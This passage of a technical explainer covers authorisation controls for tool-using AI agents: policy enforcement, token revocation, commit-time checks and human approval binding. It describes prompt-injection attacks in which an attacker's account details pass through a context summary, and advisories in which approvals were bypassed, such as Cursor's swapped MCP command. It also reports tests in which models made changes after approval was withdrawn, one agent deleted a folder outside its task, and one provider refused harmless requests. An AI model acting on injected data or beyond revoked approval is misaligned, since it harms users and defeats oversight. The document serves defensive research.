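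Attack success scores on the AgentDojo benchmark can understate or overstate the harm done. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into rules for tool calls, reduced attack success against two models from 46.5% and 44.1% to zero on the benchmark's banking tasks. But attackers still diverted payments to payees that the agent already knew, and on the office tasks, one of the models deleted data on an attacker's orders in nine cases. The score missed both kinds of harm. On the Slack tasks, one protected model had an attack success score of 10.5%, although no malicious call had changed anything.

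### When a summary takes the user's place

Permissions based on a request are only as trustworthy as the text they come from. If a user asks an agent to pay the rent to the account in the landlord's letter, the request justifies a payment, but the recipient's account details come from the letter. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also warns that requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for more access than the user intended.

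Long conversations make this problem worse. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read at once, the agent's software replaces the earlier messages with a model-written summary, a process called context compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Every time, the software inserted the summary as the latest user message, which is where Progent looks for the user's request. Text from an attacker's document can therefore end up in the summary and reach the policy writer as if the user had written it.

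Progent's own integrations write one policy at the start of a session, so a later summary cannot change it. But when Fei and colleagues gave agents two tasks in a row, agents with a fixed policy completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 for agents given a new policy for each request. The researchers used a new policy for each request in their attack tests, so the attack results apply mainly to long sessions with several tasks.

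In the clearest test, the user told the agent the landlord's account number, then asked what a notice said. The notice came from an attacker and contained a different account number, without any instruction to use it. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when GPT-4o wrote them, and in 59% when the newer GPT-5.5 did. Policies based on the user's own words never allowed it. An agent acting under the summary-based policies completed the wrong payment in 33 of 80 episodes.

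Better summaries helped against cruder attacks. Two newer models flagged injected instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address. They mostly didn't flag the account or address when the attacker presented it as ordinary data, which looks much like a genuine record.

Fei and colleagues prove that this difficulty has no purely textual solution. Let p_L be the probability that a system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's record. If the system sees only text, with no independent evidence of who wrote it, then:

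p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different they are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. A better model may notice smaller differences. But if an attacker imitates genuine records perfectly, the distance is 0, and the system accepts the forgery as often as the real record, however good its model is.

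The proposed remedy lets the agent keep reading the summary but gives the policy writer the user's original messages. The software stores each message word for word and adds a cryptographic tag when it arrives. Before Progent writes a new policy, a gate checks the tags, the order of the messages and their total number. Without the count, an attacker could leave out a message in which the user cancelled an earlier instruction. If any check fails, the agent receives an empty policy that allows no tool calls.

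The researchers tested the gate in 40 attacked episodes. Without it, the attacker completed seven actions. With it, the attacker completed none while the agent read the summary. The effect on usefulness depended on what the agent read:

| What the agent read | Basis of the policy | Tasks completed | Attacker actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary in the user's place | Summary | 9 | 7 |
| Summary in the user's place | User's messages, through the gate | 13 | 0 |
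| Summary labelled as a tool result | User's messages, through the gate | 19 | 0 |
| User's messages only | User's messages, through the gate | 26 | 1 |
| Full conversation before compaction | User's request | 27 | 2 |

The one attack that got through the gate had also succeeded before compaction. The gate cannot fix a request that was too broad from the start, and a few of its policies still allowed the attacker's action because the user had not specified the recipient. If the user relies on a document for the account number, the company still needs to verify who sent that document.

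Fei and colleagues also tried eight attacks on the gate itself, such as replaying old messages, and none put the attacker's text into the policy writer's input in 608 trials. The evidence comes from replayed benchmark sessions, and the researchers haven't yet built the gate into a working product. The gate also relies on keeping the cryptographic keys where the agent cannot reach them, which is harder if the agent can run code on the same machine.

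OpenAI has adopted a simpler form of the idea in Codex, where the program that reviews risky actions now treats summaries as the assistant's words. When the researchers altered a saved summary to request a payment, the earlier reviewer approved 5 of 33 calls and the newer one approved none. The researchers' copy of the simpler method failed when an attacker replayed old messages through a file the agent could edit, so companies that store conversations in files their agents can edit need the stronger checks.

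Compaction can also remove constraints that the user set. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which summaries kept an average of 17% of them. Developers can reduce this loss by storing the constraints separately, or by replacing old tool results with placeholders instead of rewriting the whole conversation.

### Widening permissions safely

If narrow permissions often stop legitimate work, users will press for broad access again. A company should therefore count wrongly refused requests as well as blocked attacks. It can run legitimate tasks under the new limits, including rare ones such as a first payment to a new supplier, and record which fail.

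When a system refuses an agent's action, it should identify the smallest missing permission. AC4A does this by subtracting the permissions the agent already has from those the action needs and showing the user what remains. The agent can then look for another way to do the task or ask for the missing permission, but it should not be able to grant it. AC4A includes a mode in which a language model adds permissions until the blocked action succeeds. Sharma and Grossman say this mode isn't secure and recommend it only for experiments or when an audit record is enough.

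Not every request for extra permission needs a person's approval. An administrator can write a rule in advance that lets the agent read more data from a trusted local source, while a person decides on payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Progent supports dividing tools this way. The person approving a request should see the exact extra action it would allow, because the few permission expansions in the Progent tests included some that helped an attacker.

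The agent should receive the extra permission in a separate token that expires after one use or a few minutes. Adding it to the existing token would let permissions accumulate, as they can under MCP's step-up process. If the task needs to change one calendar event, the token should allow changes only to that event, not to the whole day.

The company should also check new values against a source the attacker is unlikely to control. If an invoice gives a new bank account, an employee can call the supplier on a number already on file. Asking the model whether the invoice looks genuine would repeat the problem Fei and colleagues identified, because the model would be judging text the attacker may have written.

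## Checking each request when it takes effect

A narrow permission protects a company only if some program blocks the requests that fall outside it. Usually one program, the policy decision point, returns "allow" or "deny", and another, the enforcement point, releases or blocks the action accordingly. Keeping them separate lets a company write its rules in one place and apply them to every tool.

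*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a common format for the requests an enforcement point sends and the replies a decision point returns, so a company can replace either program without rebuilding the other. Members of the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, approved the specification by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions (Jordan, 2026, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*).

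### What a request must carry

Under this standard, each request names a subject, an action and a resource, which correspond to the caller, the operation and the object. It can also include context, such as the time. For the purchasing agent's $1,200 payment, the enforcement point might send:

```json
{
  "subject":  {"type": "agent", "id": "purchasing-agent",
               "properties": {"acting_for": "bookkeeper"}},
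  "action":   {"name": "approve_payment",
               "properties": {"amount_usd": 1200, "to_account": "supplier-88"}},
  "resource": {"type": "invoice", "id": "0317",
               "properties": {"status": "unpaid"}},
  "context":  {"time": "2026-10-07T09:00:00Z"}
}
```

The standard lets the company choose names such as `acting_for` and `to_account`. Many decision points keep no records of their own and rely on the enforcement point for every relevant detail. If the enforcement point leaves out the amount, the decision point cannot apply a $1,200 limit. If the enforcement point leaves out the bookkeeper, the decision can depend only on the agent's permissions, and the agent can become a confused deputy.

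Each detail also needs a trustworthy source. The caller's identity should come from a verified token, and the invoice's status from the payment system's own records. The model chooses the amount and the account, so the enforcement point must submit for checking exactly the values it will later execute.

An enforcement point can send several authorisation requests in one message. By default the decision point evaluates all of them, but the enforcement point can instruct it to stop at the first denial or the first approval. Stopping at the first approval is dangerous when an action needs two permissions, such as reading a contract and then paying an invoice. Approval to read the contract could end the check before the decision point evaluates the payment.

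### Where to put the enforcement point

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places an enforcement point between the agent and every tool, usually as a gateway in front of the tool server. The gateway can let an agent read data but stop it from placing an order or moving money.

A gateway checks only the calls that pass through it, and the compromised PDF plugin could try to contact the payment server directly. The company has to close every other route to the payment server or put a check in the server itself. A check inside the agent's own software is the easiest to bypass, because a program that contacts the server directly never runs that check.

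### Why the model must not make the decision

Although the language model has more information about the task than any other part of the system, that information may include text planted by an attacker. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore treats the model's tool calls as proposals for another program to evaluate. That program needs information about who delegated authority to whom and where the text that led to the proposal came from. Both matter for an email inbox, for example, because the agent needs permission to read it and the emails may contain an attacker's instructions.

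An ordinary program is also easier to test. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) requires that the same inputs under the same policy produce the same decision. A security team can then try a rule on sample requests before using it and reproduce any refusal later.

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested how five models handled such decisions in 54 synthetic tasks. In the altered versions of each task, a validation result showed that a fact the model needed was no longer valid, and the model had to commit the action or abort it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, committed 207 of 215 flagged actions. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4 but also aborted all 54 valid actions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B committed no flagged actions but aborted more than half of the valid ones.

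GPT-5.6 Sol's output called for rechecking the facts, which the test did not permit, so the model might have completed more valid tasks in a real system. Even so, a simple program that followed the flag would have made none of these mistakes.

A model can still help write the rules, as it does in Progent. *Sapien* (2026) uses a similar design but reports refused calls to the agent instead of interrupting the user, so the agent can look for a permitted way to continue.

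### Human review and outages

Some payments that the policy allows still deserve a person's attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds "review" as a third decision, which sends the action to a person and records their answer. The Authorization API's decision can only be `true` or `false`, although its reply may include further instructions.

When a payment needs review, the decision point should return `false` with a note that approval is required. An enforcement point that ignores the note will still block the payment. If the decision point instead returns `true` on condition that someone approves, an enforcement point that cannot interpret the condition might release the money, because the standard allows it to reject such a reply but doesn't require it to.

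If the decision service is unavailable, an enforcement point can fail closed, blocking every action until the service returns, or fail open, allowing every action. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from the authorisation vendor Permit.io, notes that failing closed can halt critical work and failing open means accepting risk. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to overload the decision service, because an outage would switch off every check.

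The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that agents stop by default in uncertain situations and refer them to a person. They also recommend that a system keep some functions working when others fail. The company might block all payments during an outage but let the agent keep reading invoices under authorisation decisions that have not expired.

The enforcement point needs to treat a timeout or an unreadable reply as a refusal. Under the Authorization API, an error in one question of a batch counts as `false`. But when the whole message fails, the enforcement point receives only an error code or nothing, so its own code has to block the action.

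### How a service learns that access has ended

A payment server can validate a token locally by checking its signature and expiry time, without contacting the authorisation server that signed and issued it. This is fast and keeps working during an outage, but the payment server won't detect if someone withdraws the token before it expires.

With live lookup, the payment server checks the token with the authorisation server for each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard way to do this. The reply shows only whether the token is active, so the payment server still needs a decision on whether to allow the action.

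The authorisation server can also push a notice to the payment server when someone withdraws a token. The payment server keeps a list of withdrawn tokens and refuses any request that uses one. This avoids a query to the authorisation server for every request. However, a notice may arrive late or not at all, and the payment server cannot detect that one is missing.

| Method | Contact with the authorisation server | How long a withdrawn token can work | During an outage |
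|---|---|---|---|
| Local validation | None for each request | Until it expires | Requests continue |
| Live lookup | At every request | From the reply until the action | Requests stop, if the server fails closed |
| Pushed notice | When someone withdraws access | Until the notice arrives, or until expiry if it is lost | Requests continue, but new withdrawals may go unnoticed |

Version numbers can protect stored decisions as well as tokens. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses an "authority epoch", a number that rises by one whenever the agent's effective permissions change. The decision point attaches the current number to each decision it makes. The enforcement point later compares the attached number with the current one, and if they differ, it rejects the decision and has to obtain a new one. A review that leaves the permissions unchanged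 doesn't raise the number, so it doesn't invalidate existing decisions. The method works only if the enforcement point has the current number. If it relies on a stored copy, it can accept outdated decisions until that copy is updated.

### When caching is acceptable

A server can reuse an "allow" only for a request that would receive the same answer. It stores each decision under a cache key, a label used to look it up. The key should include the caller, the action with its arguments, the object and the policy version. Including the policy version makes every older "allow" unusable as soon as a company tightens its rules.

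Vulners' *Possible bypass of token claim validation when OAuth2 Introspection caching is enabled* describes a flaw caused by an incomplete cache key. A program checked that a token had one scope and cached the result. Until the cache expired, someone could use the token at an address that required a different scope, and the program could accept it without checking for that scope.

A stored decision should also expire no later than the token behind it:

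cache expiry = min(decision time + cache limit, token expiry)

The server must not extend a cached decision's expiry time when it reuses the decision. If each use restarted a five-minute limit, an attacker making one payment a minute could keep using the old "allow" decision indefinitely.

Even with a complete key and a short expiry, caching suits some actions better than others. Reading a catalogue of office supplies for five minutes after losing access does little harm. Caching suits payments poorly, because an "allow" depends on the invoice being unpaid, which is no longer true once the payment is made. A cached "deny" is safer than a cached "allow", although it may keep someone out for a few minutes after an administrator has granted access.

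### The stale window in money

If an attacker makes r payments a minute, each worth a dollars, and the stale window lasts W minutes, the most the attacker can take after the company withdraws access is:

loss = r × W × a

At the purchasing agent's limit of one $50,000 payment a minute, the worst cases are as follows:

| How the payment server checks | Longest stale window | Payments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
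| Live lookup, with the result cached for 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 | $250,000 |
| Local validation of a 60-minute token | 60 minutes | 60 | $3 million |
| Local validation, with a 5-minute cache that can outlive the token | 65 minutes | 65 | $3.25 million |

In the last case, the server validates the token just before it expires and reuses the result for another five minutes. Making the cached result expire when the token does would prevent those five payments.

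The figures assume that the company withdraws access just after the server caches a result or the agent receives a token. If the withdrawal comes at a random moment, the first two windows will be half as long on average. They could be much longer if the attacker can still obtain new tokens, so the company has to revoke refresh tokens too. The figures exclude payments the attacker made before anyone noticed.

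### Why a fresh check may still allow the attack

Suppose the attacker asks for $50,000 to go to their own account while the agent's permission is still in force. The server has already approved one genuine payment that morning. This table shows what happens to the attacker's request:

| | Server reuses its "allow" for the agent's payments | Server makes a fresh check |
|---|---|---|
| Broad permission: any payment up to $50,000 | Payment goes through | Payment goes through |
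| Narrow permission: invoice 0317, $1,200, the supplier's account | Payment goes through, because the stored "allow" omits the amount and account | Server refuses |

The broad policy permits this payment, so a fresh check approves it too. With a narrower permission, the check would reject it, but if the cache key leaves out details the decision depends on, the system can still apply the morning's decision to a different payment.

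### Commit-time authorisation

Even a fresh decision can go out of date before the action takes effect. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* sets out a procedure in which a program evaluates the policy, asks a person for approval if necessary, and then runs the tool without evaluating the policy again. If the person takes an hour to reply, the policy decision is an hour old when the tool runs.

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, in which a service checks authority in the same indivisible step that makes a change permanent. A survey in the same work found security advisories for agent products in which an approval did not cover the executed action or had outlived the facts behind it. To prevent both faults, the service requires five conditions:

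| Condition | Meaning | Example for invoice 0317 |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | An approval for this exact action is still in force | The finance team has not withdrawn its approval |
| Current facts | The facts behind the approval have not changed | The invoice is the version the approver saw |
| Completed dependencies | Any earlier steps the action relies on have finished | The warehouse has confirmed the delivery |
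| Exact match | The service will execute what the grant covers | The amount, account and invoice number are the same |
| Permitted path | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the route by which the request came | The sub-agent making the payment still has the job |

All five conditions must be satisfied by the same justification, meaning one approval and its supporting evidence. If a service checks each condition separately, it can combine parts of different approvals and accept a request that nobody approved.

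Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, which becomes version 8. The manager gives approval 4 for version 8 but later withdraws that approval, and nobody withdraws approval 3.

| | Is the approval live? | Ticket version it was given for | Is that version current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | 7 | No |
| Approval 4 | No | 8 | Yes |

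A poorly designed service searches for a live approval and finds approval 3. It then searches for evidence about the current version and finds the record that came with approval 4. The approval and the record are both genuine and current, but no live approval covers a change to version 8.

In logical notation, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every", the two tests differ only in their order:

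Correct: ∃ justification J, ∀ condition c, J satisfies c

Faulty: ∀ condition c, ∃ justification J, J satisfies c

Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, avoids this fault by requiring each piece of evidence to carry the signed identifier of the justification it belongs to, and rejecting any set with mixed identifiers. It also checks every complete justification available, so if a second manager has given a valid approval for version 8, the change can still go ahead. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this kind of mixing only in constructed cases, so its frequency in real systems is unknown.

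### Joining the check to the write

When one database holds both the approvals and the payments, the service can lock the relevant records, check the five conditions, record the payment and then release the lock. A withdrawal of approval that arrives while the records are locked has to wait. If it arrives earlier, the check fails and no payment happens.

Companies often keep approvals and payments in separate services, so one lock cannot cover both. In that case, CommitGate has the approval service issue a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact action. The payment service uses up the reservation in the same step that records the payment.

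A reservation can remain valid after its approval is withdrawn. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, set to expire at tick 12. Someone withdrew the approval at tick 11, but the reservation still worked at tick 12. It no longer worked at tick 13. If a reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of a common time, the action can happen no later than τ + 2ε seconds after the reservation is issued. The services check dependencies and the permitted path only when they issue the reservation, so they can miss a later change to either.

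Reservations can also protect a limit that several sub-agents share. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), an agent that is allowed to buy one item delegates the purchase to two sub-agents. The system has to check the remaining quantity and reserve it in one indivisible step. Otherwise, both sub-agents could pass the check before either reserves the item.

None of this can recall information that has already left the company, so the service must complete its checks before it takes an action such as sending a confidential file.

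### What the proofs cover

Santos-Grueiro checked the design using Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The main theorem is that if every write passes through the protected service, and each check and its write happen as one indivisible step, then every recorded change had at least one complete, valid justification when it happened.

The proof works through the log one change at a time. The log starts empty, so it contains no unjustified changes. The service adds a change only after finding a valid justification for it in the current state, and nothing can alter that state between the check and the write. Every change in the log was therefore justified when the service wrote it.

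Counterexamples in Lean show that an unauthorised change can get through when an assumption fails. A program might write without using the protected service, the service might act on an earlier check after someone withdraws the approval, or the policy might leave out a relevant fact. The proofs also assume that the approval service and other issuers of evidence are honest. They don't cover crashes or show that the Python programs match the model.

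An outside test illustrates how much the results depend on the policy. Santos-Grueiro reports that the designer of another system built a version of commit-time authorisation and found invalid changes in 44.5% of cases, compared with none for a third system, CONTINUITY. The test came from CONTINUITY's suite, which includes requirements beyond those of commit-time authorisation, and the rebuilt version used a different policy and write service from the original.

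### How models respond when approval changes

These checks might be less urgent if models reliably noticed when they had lost permission and stopped. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do in 18 tasks on local services. Each model had instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the model's first preparation step or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact that the approval depended on.

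In some runs the model received no signal of the change. In others it received a notice, or had a tool that could look up the current status. This table shows how often each model completed the task through an unauthorised change when no protected service stood in the way:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
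| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider refused many requests, including harmless ones, as possible cyber misuse. The runs it answered are therefore not a random sample.

The test design guaranteed part of the "no signal" result. When the owner withdrew an approval or cancelled a path, the model had no way to find out, so completing the task was bound to be unauthorised. The 14 cases where the model could have discovered the change with its ordinary tools are more informative. In those cases, GPT-5.6 Sol still made 8 unauthorised changes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 9 and Gemma made 13.

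Notices helped every model. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, it sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive, so the total overstates how often it ignored one. A status tool helped only when the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status in 34 of 36 runs and made 2 unauthorised changes, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked it in 12 runs and made 22.

Developers should therefore send notices to agents, but should not rely on those notices for security. The models in this test had clear instructions and faced no attacker. A compromised plugin that calls the payment server directly would never read the notice, and the owner may withdraw approval after the model has sent its last message.

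### Successful tasks without permission

Standard tests of agents can miss these failures. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which the agent changes an address, returns goods or cancels an order. Santos-Grueiro then added a rule that let someone withdraw permission to change the account. In one set of runs, permission was withdrawn just before the agent's first change.

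Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models made the change in all 12 of their runs, and Qwen made it once. The official scorer gave all 13 runs full credit because it compares only the final database with the expected one. When a model checked the status and found that permission had been withdrawn, it did not change the account. A protected version blocked every change whose permission had been withdrawn, but this result was guaranteed because the service checked the same permission that the experiment used to judge the change.

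The same problem appeared in longer coding work. The models used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, to fix old bugs in an existing software project and then publish the result. In some runs, the owner withdrew approval to publish to production (the live version) without telling the agent. A release service that checked only the state of the code published all 12 unapproved fixes from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The code passed its tests every time, so a score based on code quality would have counted these runs as successes.

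A protected release service published to production all 12 fixes with valid approval and none of the unapproved ones. This again follows from the design, because only the protected service checked the approval. The agents' behaviour after a refusal was less predictable. In 11 of 12 runs they published to staging, a test environment for which they had separate approval, and in the other they stopped. The release instructions named this alternative, so the result doesn't show that agents would find one unaided. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached publication, so their runs provide little evidence either way.

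### Which checks stopped unauthorised changes

Santos-Grueiro also compared several defences, using the same agent request for each. A model prepared a change to a ticket, and then someone withdrew the approval without altering the ticket. The approvals and tickets belonged to separate services.

| What the system checked | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
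|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unauthorised change | Unauthorised change |
| The ticket's version, together with the write | Unauthorised change | Unauthorised change |
| The approval and the ticket, shortly before the write | Refused | Unauthorised change |
| CommitGate, with a reservation used together with the write | Refused | Refused |

Every defence let valid changes through. Repeated runs always gave the same result, but they don't strengthen the evidence, because the timing and the defence determine the outcome for a given request. In the last column, the withdrawal came after CommitGate's initial check but before the approval service issued the reservation. In the single-service tests, a service that made all the same checks itself, in the same step as its write, was equally safe.

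Tests with LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, show why a protected service is needed even when a person approves every action. LangChain showed the model the ticket, waited for approval and then made the change without rechecking. In 23 runs, it made all 28 changes even though the owner had already altered something the approval depended on, whereas CommitGate refused all 28. The model had no turn between the alteration and the write, so notifying it could not have prevented the write.

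In another LangChain case, nobody interfered. A person had approved two changes to version 7 of a ticket, and the model combined them. The first change turned the ticket into version 8, which made the second approval out of date. LangChain applied both changes, while the protected service refused the second, so the agent had to seek a new approval.

### The cost in time and refused work

CommitGate added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the median time of the initial check, compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy. Both programs checked authority, so this difference measures the time added by CommitGate's method, not by checking authority itself. The complete path, including the reservation and the write, took a median of about 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is short compared with the seconds a model often takes to choose an action. The services ran on one desktop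 or in one cloud zone, and longer distances would add delay.

Refused work can be a larger problem. When sixteen workers shared one client program and reservations lasted 100 milliseconds, almost no changes finished in time, because the client took a median of 342 milliseconds to use each reservation. When each worker had its own client, more than 95% of changes to separate records finished. A company should therefore measure its normal delay before choosing an expiry time.

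Longer reservations don't help when workers compete for the same record. When sixteen workers tried to change one record, only one change succeeded each time, and it made the other fifteen approvals out of date. A worker whose change is refused has to read the record again and, if necessary, ask for new approval.

Developers can reduce unnecessary refusals by tying each approval only to the facts that the action depends on. In a test across three services, approvals tied to a service-wide counter blocked nine harmless actions after something unrelated had changed. Approvals tied to action-specific facts allowed all nine. Both methods blocked the six actions that were no longer authorised.

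## Making a human approval cover one exact action

Most agent products ask for approval by showing a person a prompt and waiting for a click. The click is an authorisation decision, and the product can store and reuse it like any other. A stored approval can then go out of date, or apply to an action the person never saw.

### What each kind of approval records

Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user before it runs `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. In Anthropic's example of the prompt, the user can approve the command once, approve it and stop further prompts for `npm test *`, switch to auto mode (in which a model checks actions in the user's place), or refuse. The asterisk stands for anything that follows the command, so the second option also covers arguments the user has never seen. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code keeps that approval permanently for the command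 and project directory. For file edits, it keeps the equivalent approval until the session ends.

Two such approvals can together allow an action that neither allows alone. `npm test` runs whatever command the project's settings file lists as its test, so an agent that can edit files and run `npm test` without asking could write a new command into that file and then run it.

| Choice | What the product usually records | What it leaves open |
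|---|---|---|
| Allow once | One pending call | Whether a file or fact behind the call changes before it runs |
| Always allow | A tool or a pattern of commands, for a session or permanently | Later arguments, files and recipients |
| Trust this folder | The folder's location | Files that someone adds or changes later, including programs |
| Approve this tool server | The server's name or its entry in a settings file | A new command in the entry, or new tools on the server |

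The stored answers need protection too. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves each project's allowed tools and trust settings in a file in the user's home directory. An agent that could edit that file might be able to approve its own future actions.

### Seventeen approvals that covered the wrong action

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories (public notices of flaws) for the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenClaw. In 12 cases, the product ran something the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed since the person gave the approval. In the other five, the product still accepted the approval after a change that should have ended it.

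One of the five concerned Cursor, which asked users only once to approve the settings entry containing the command that starts an MCP server. Check Point Research, which found the flaw, showed that an attacker could add an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor ran the new command without asking, and again whenever the colleague reopened the program. The attacker needed permission to change the shared code or a way to write files on the victim's machine, according to MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025). Since version 1.3, Cursor has asked for a new approval when the entry changes.

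In one case, the user approved a Claude Code plugin at one exact commit (a saved version of its code), but Claude Code could instead run the newest code on a branch with the same name as the commit. Claude Code now checks that the code it downloaded is the approved version. In another case, OpenClaw's prompt left out some of a command's arguments, so the user approved only the visible part and OpenClaw ran the whole command. The prompt now shows every argument.

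The 17 cases can be grouped by how the executed action differed from the approved one:

| Difference | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Something changed after the approval | 5 | A script kept its name but had new contents |
| Another command or other arguments | 4 | Approval for one exact command also covered the same program with other arguments |
| Details missing from the prompt | 2 | The screen left out some arguments |
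| Another folder, machine or environment | 5 | An approved file transfer ran on a different machine |
| Another version of the code | 1 | A plugin came from a branch instead of the approved commit |

Most of the fixes added a check when the action runs. But seven changed what the product stores or shows the user, because a later check cannot compare an action with details that nobody recorded. "Always allow" can also work safely, as long as the product records the full scope the user approved and compares every later call with it.

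Searching for these flaws under their official category, time-of-check to time-of-use, would miss most of them. Vendors put four of the five later-change cases in that category, but none of the other 12. MITRE lists the Cursor case as command injection. The problem is also older than AI agents. In 2024, a flaw in Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software, let users rerun a script after someone had withdrawn its approval.

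Santos-Grueiro set the inclusion rules before reading the advisories. Each advisory had to name a version that fixed the flaw, an approval or policy, and a lasting effect outside the scope of that approval or policy. The rules excluded forged approvals, actions that ran with no approval, and errors in how a product parsed commands. Santos-Grueiro left out four more cases because their meaning was open to dispute. A language model separately applied the same rules, and its results matched 18 of the 21 inclusion decisions.

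The sample can't show how often approvals fail. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, which may have more flaws than the other products, or its developers may publish more of them. Flaws that vendors have not fixed or disclosed are missing. The survey does show that these faults reached released products from three developers, and testers can use the table as a list of things to try.

### How agent frameworks bind an approval

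Developers building their own agents usually rely on a framework to pause the agent and pass on a person's answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes this pause as a point where a person or a policy can approve or reject a sensitive action. Frameworks differ in how they connect the answer to the action that follows. The table's details for LangChain and OpenHands come from Santos-Grueiro's examination of particular versions.

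| Framework | How it connects the approval to the action | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain 1.4.4 | By the call's position in the list of pending calls | It doesn't recheck the approval or outside facts when the tool runs |
| OpenHands SDK 1.47.0 | One confirmation releases every pending action | It doesn't recheck them either, and one answer can cover several actions |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | By the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments | Facts outside the arguments can change |
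| Claude Code | By the stored permission, with a recheck of where a path leads when it opens a file | The path check protects only file access |

If approvals are matched to pending calls by their position in a list, an application that reorders the calls before returning the answers could attach a "yes" to the wrong call. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids this with a fingerprint, a short value computed from the call's arguments that changes whenever they change. But the fingerprint of `sh ./script.sh` stays the same if someone rewrites the script, so a developer also has to record a fingerprint of the script's contents.

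OpenAI limits a single approval to one call, but a developer can set `always_approve=True` to extend it to every later call to that tool in the run. OpenAI's Codex is harder to assess because its documentation doesn't explain what a one-time approval binds, according to Santos-Grueiro.

None of the four covers every fact an approval can depend on, so a developer who uses any of them may still need commit-time authorisation in the service that makes the change.

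### Graded permissions in "Options, Not Clicks"

The usual prompt lets a user approve either one call to a tool or every future call to it. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) proposes choices in between. Its program, ConLeash, sits between an agent and its MCP servers. When the agent tries to search `/project/sales/` for prices, the user can allow a search of the current file or of the whole sales folder. If the agent later tries to search `/home/`, ConLeash prompts the user again, whereas a plain "always allow" for the search tool would let that call through.

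ConLeash describes each call by its input location (I), its output location (O), the sensitivity of the data (S) and its effects (E), such as reading, writing or deleting. A new call c fits within an approved boundary b only if all four parts fit:

c ⊑ b ⇔ (I_c ⊑ I_b) ∧ (O_c ⊑ O_b) ∧ (S_c ⊆ S_b) ∧ (E_c ⊆ E_b)

The symbol ⊑ means "is no broader than". If the user lets the agent read ordinary files in the sales folder, that approval covers reading another price list there. It doesn't cover deleting the list, which has a different effect, or emailing it, which has a different output location. If two equally specific rules disagree, or no rule applies, ConLeash asks the user.

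Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending files outside `/project/` to external recipients, and these override every approval. ConLeash carries each file's sensitivity label along with its data, so if an agent compresses a confidential file and tries to email the archive, the prohibition still applies. A language model assigns the labels and translates the prohibitions, and an ordinary program makes each decision.

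The researchers tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls that a language model wrote from the descriptions of 13 real MCP servers. It made the right decision at 98.2% of steps. The correct answers came from simulating ConLeash's own rules, so this figure mainly measures how consistently the model labels calls, not whether the boundaries match what users want. ConLeash was less reliable at enforcing prohibitions, blocking 86.4% of the sequences that broke one using a single server and 73.9% of those using several.

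Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Of 1,435 tool calls, 291 went beyond what the user had approved, by ConLeash's definition. ConLeash detected 278 of them, Claude Code's auto mode blocked six, and "always allow" stopped none. The comparison favours ConLeash because auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, while most of these calls were ordinary actions in a new place. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode treated this as a routine file operation.

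The 278 detections amount to about one in five calls. If each led to a prompt, developers would still face many interruptions.

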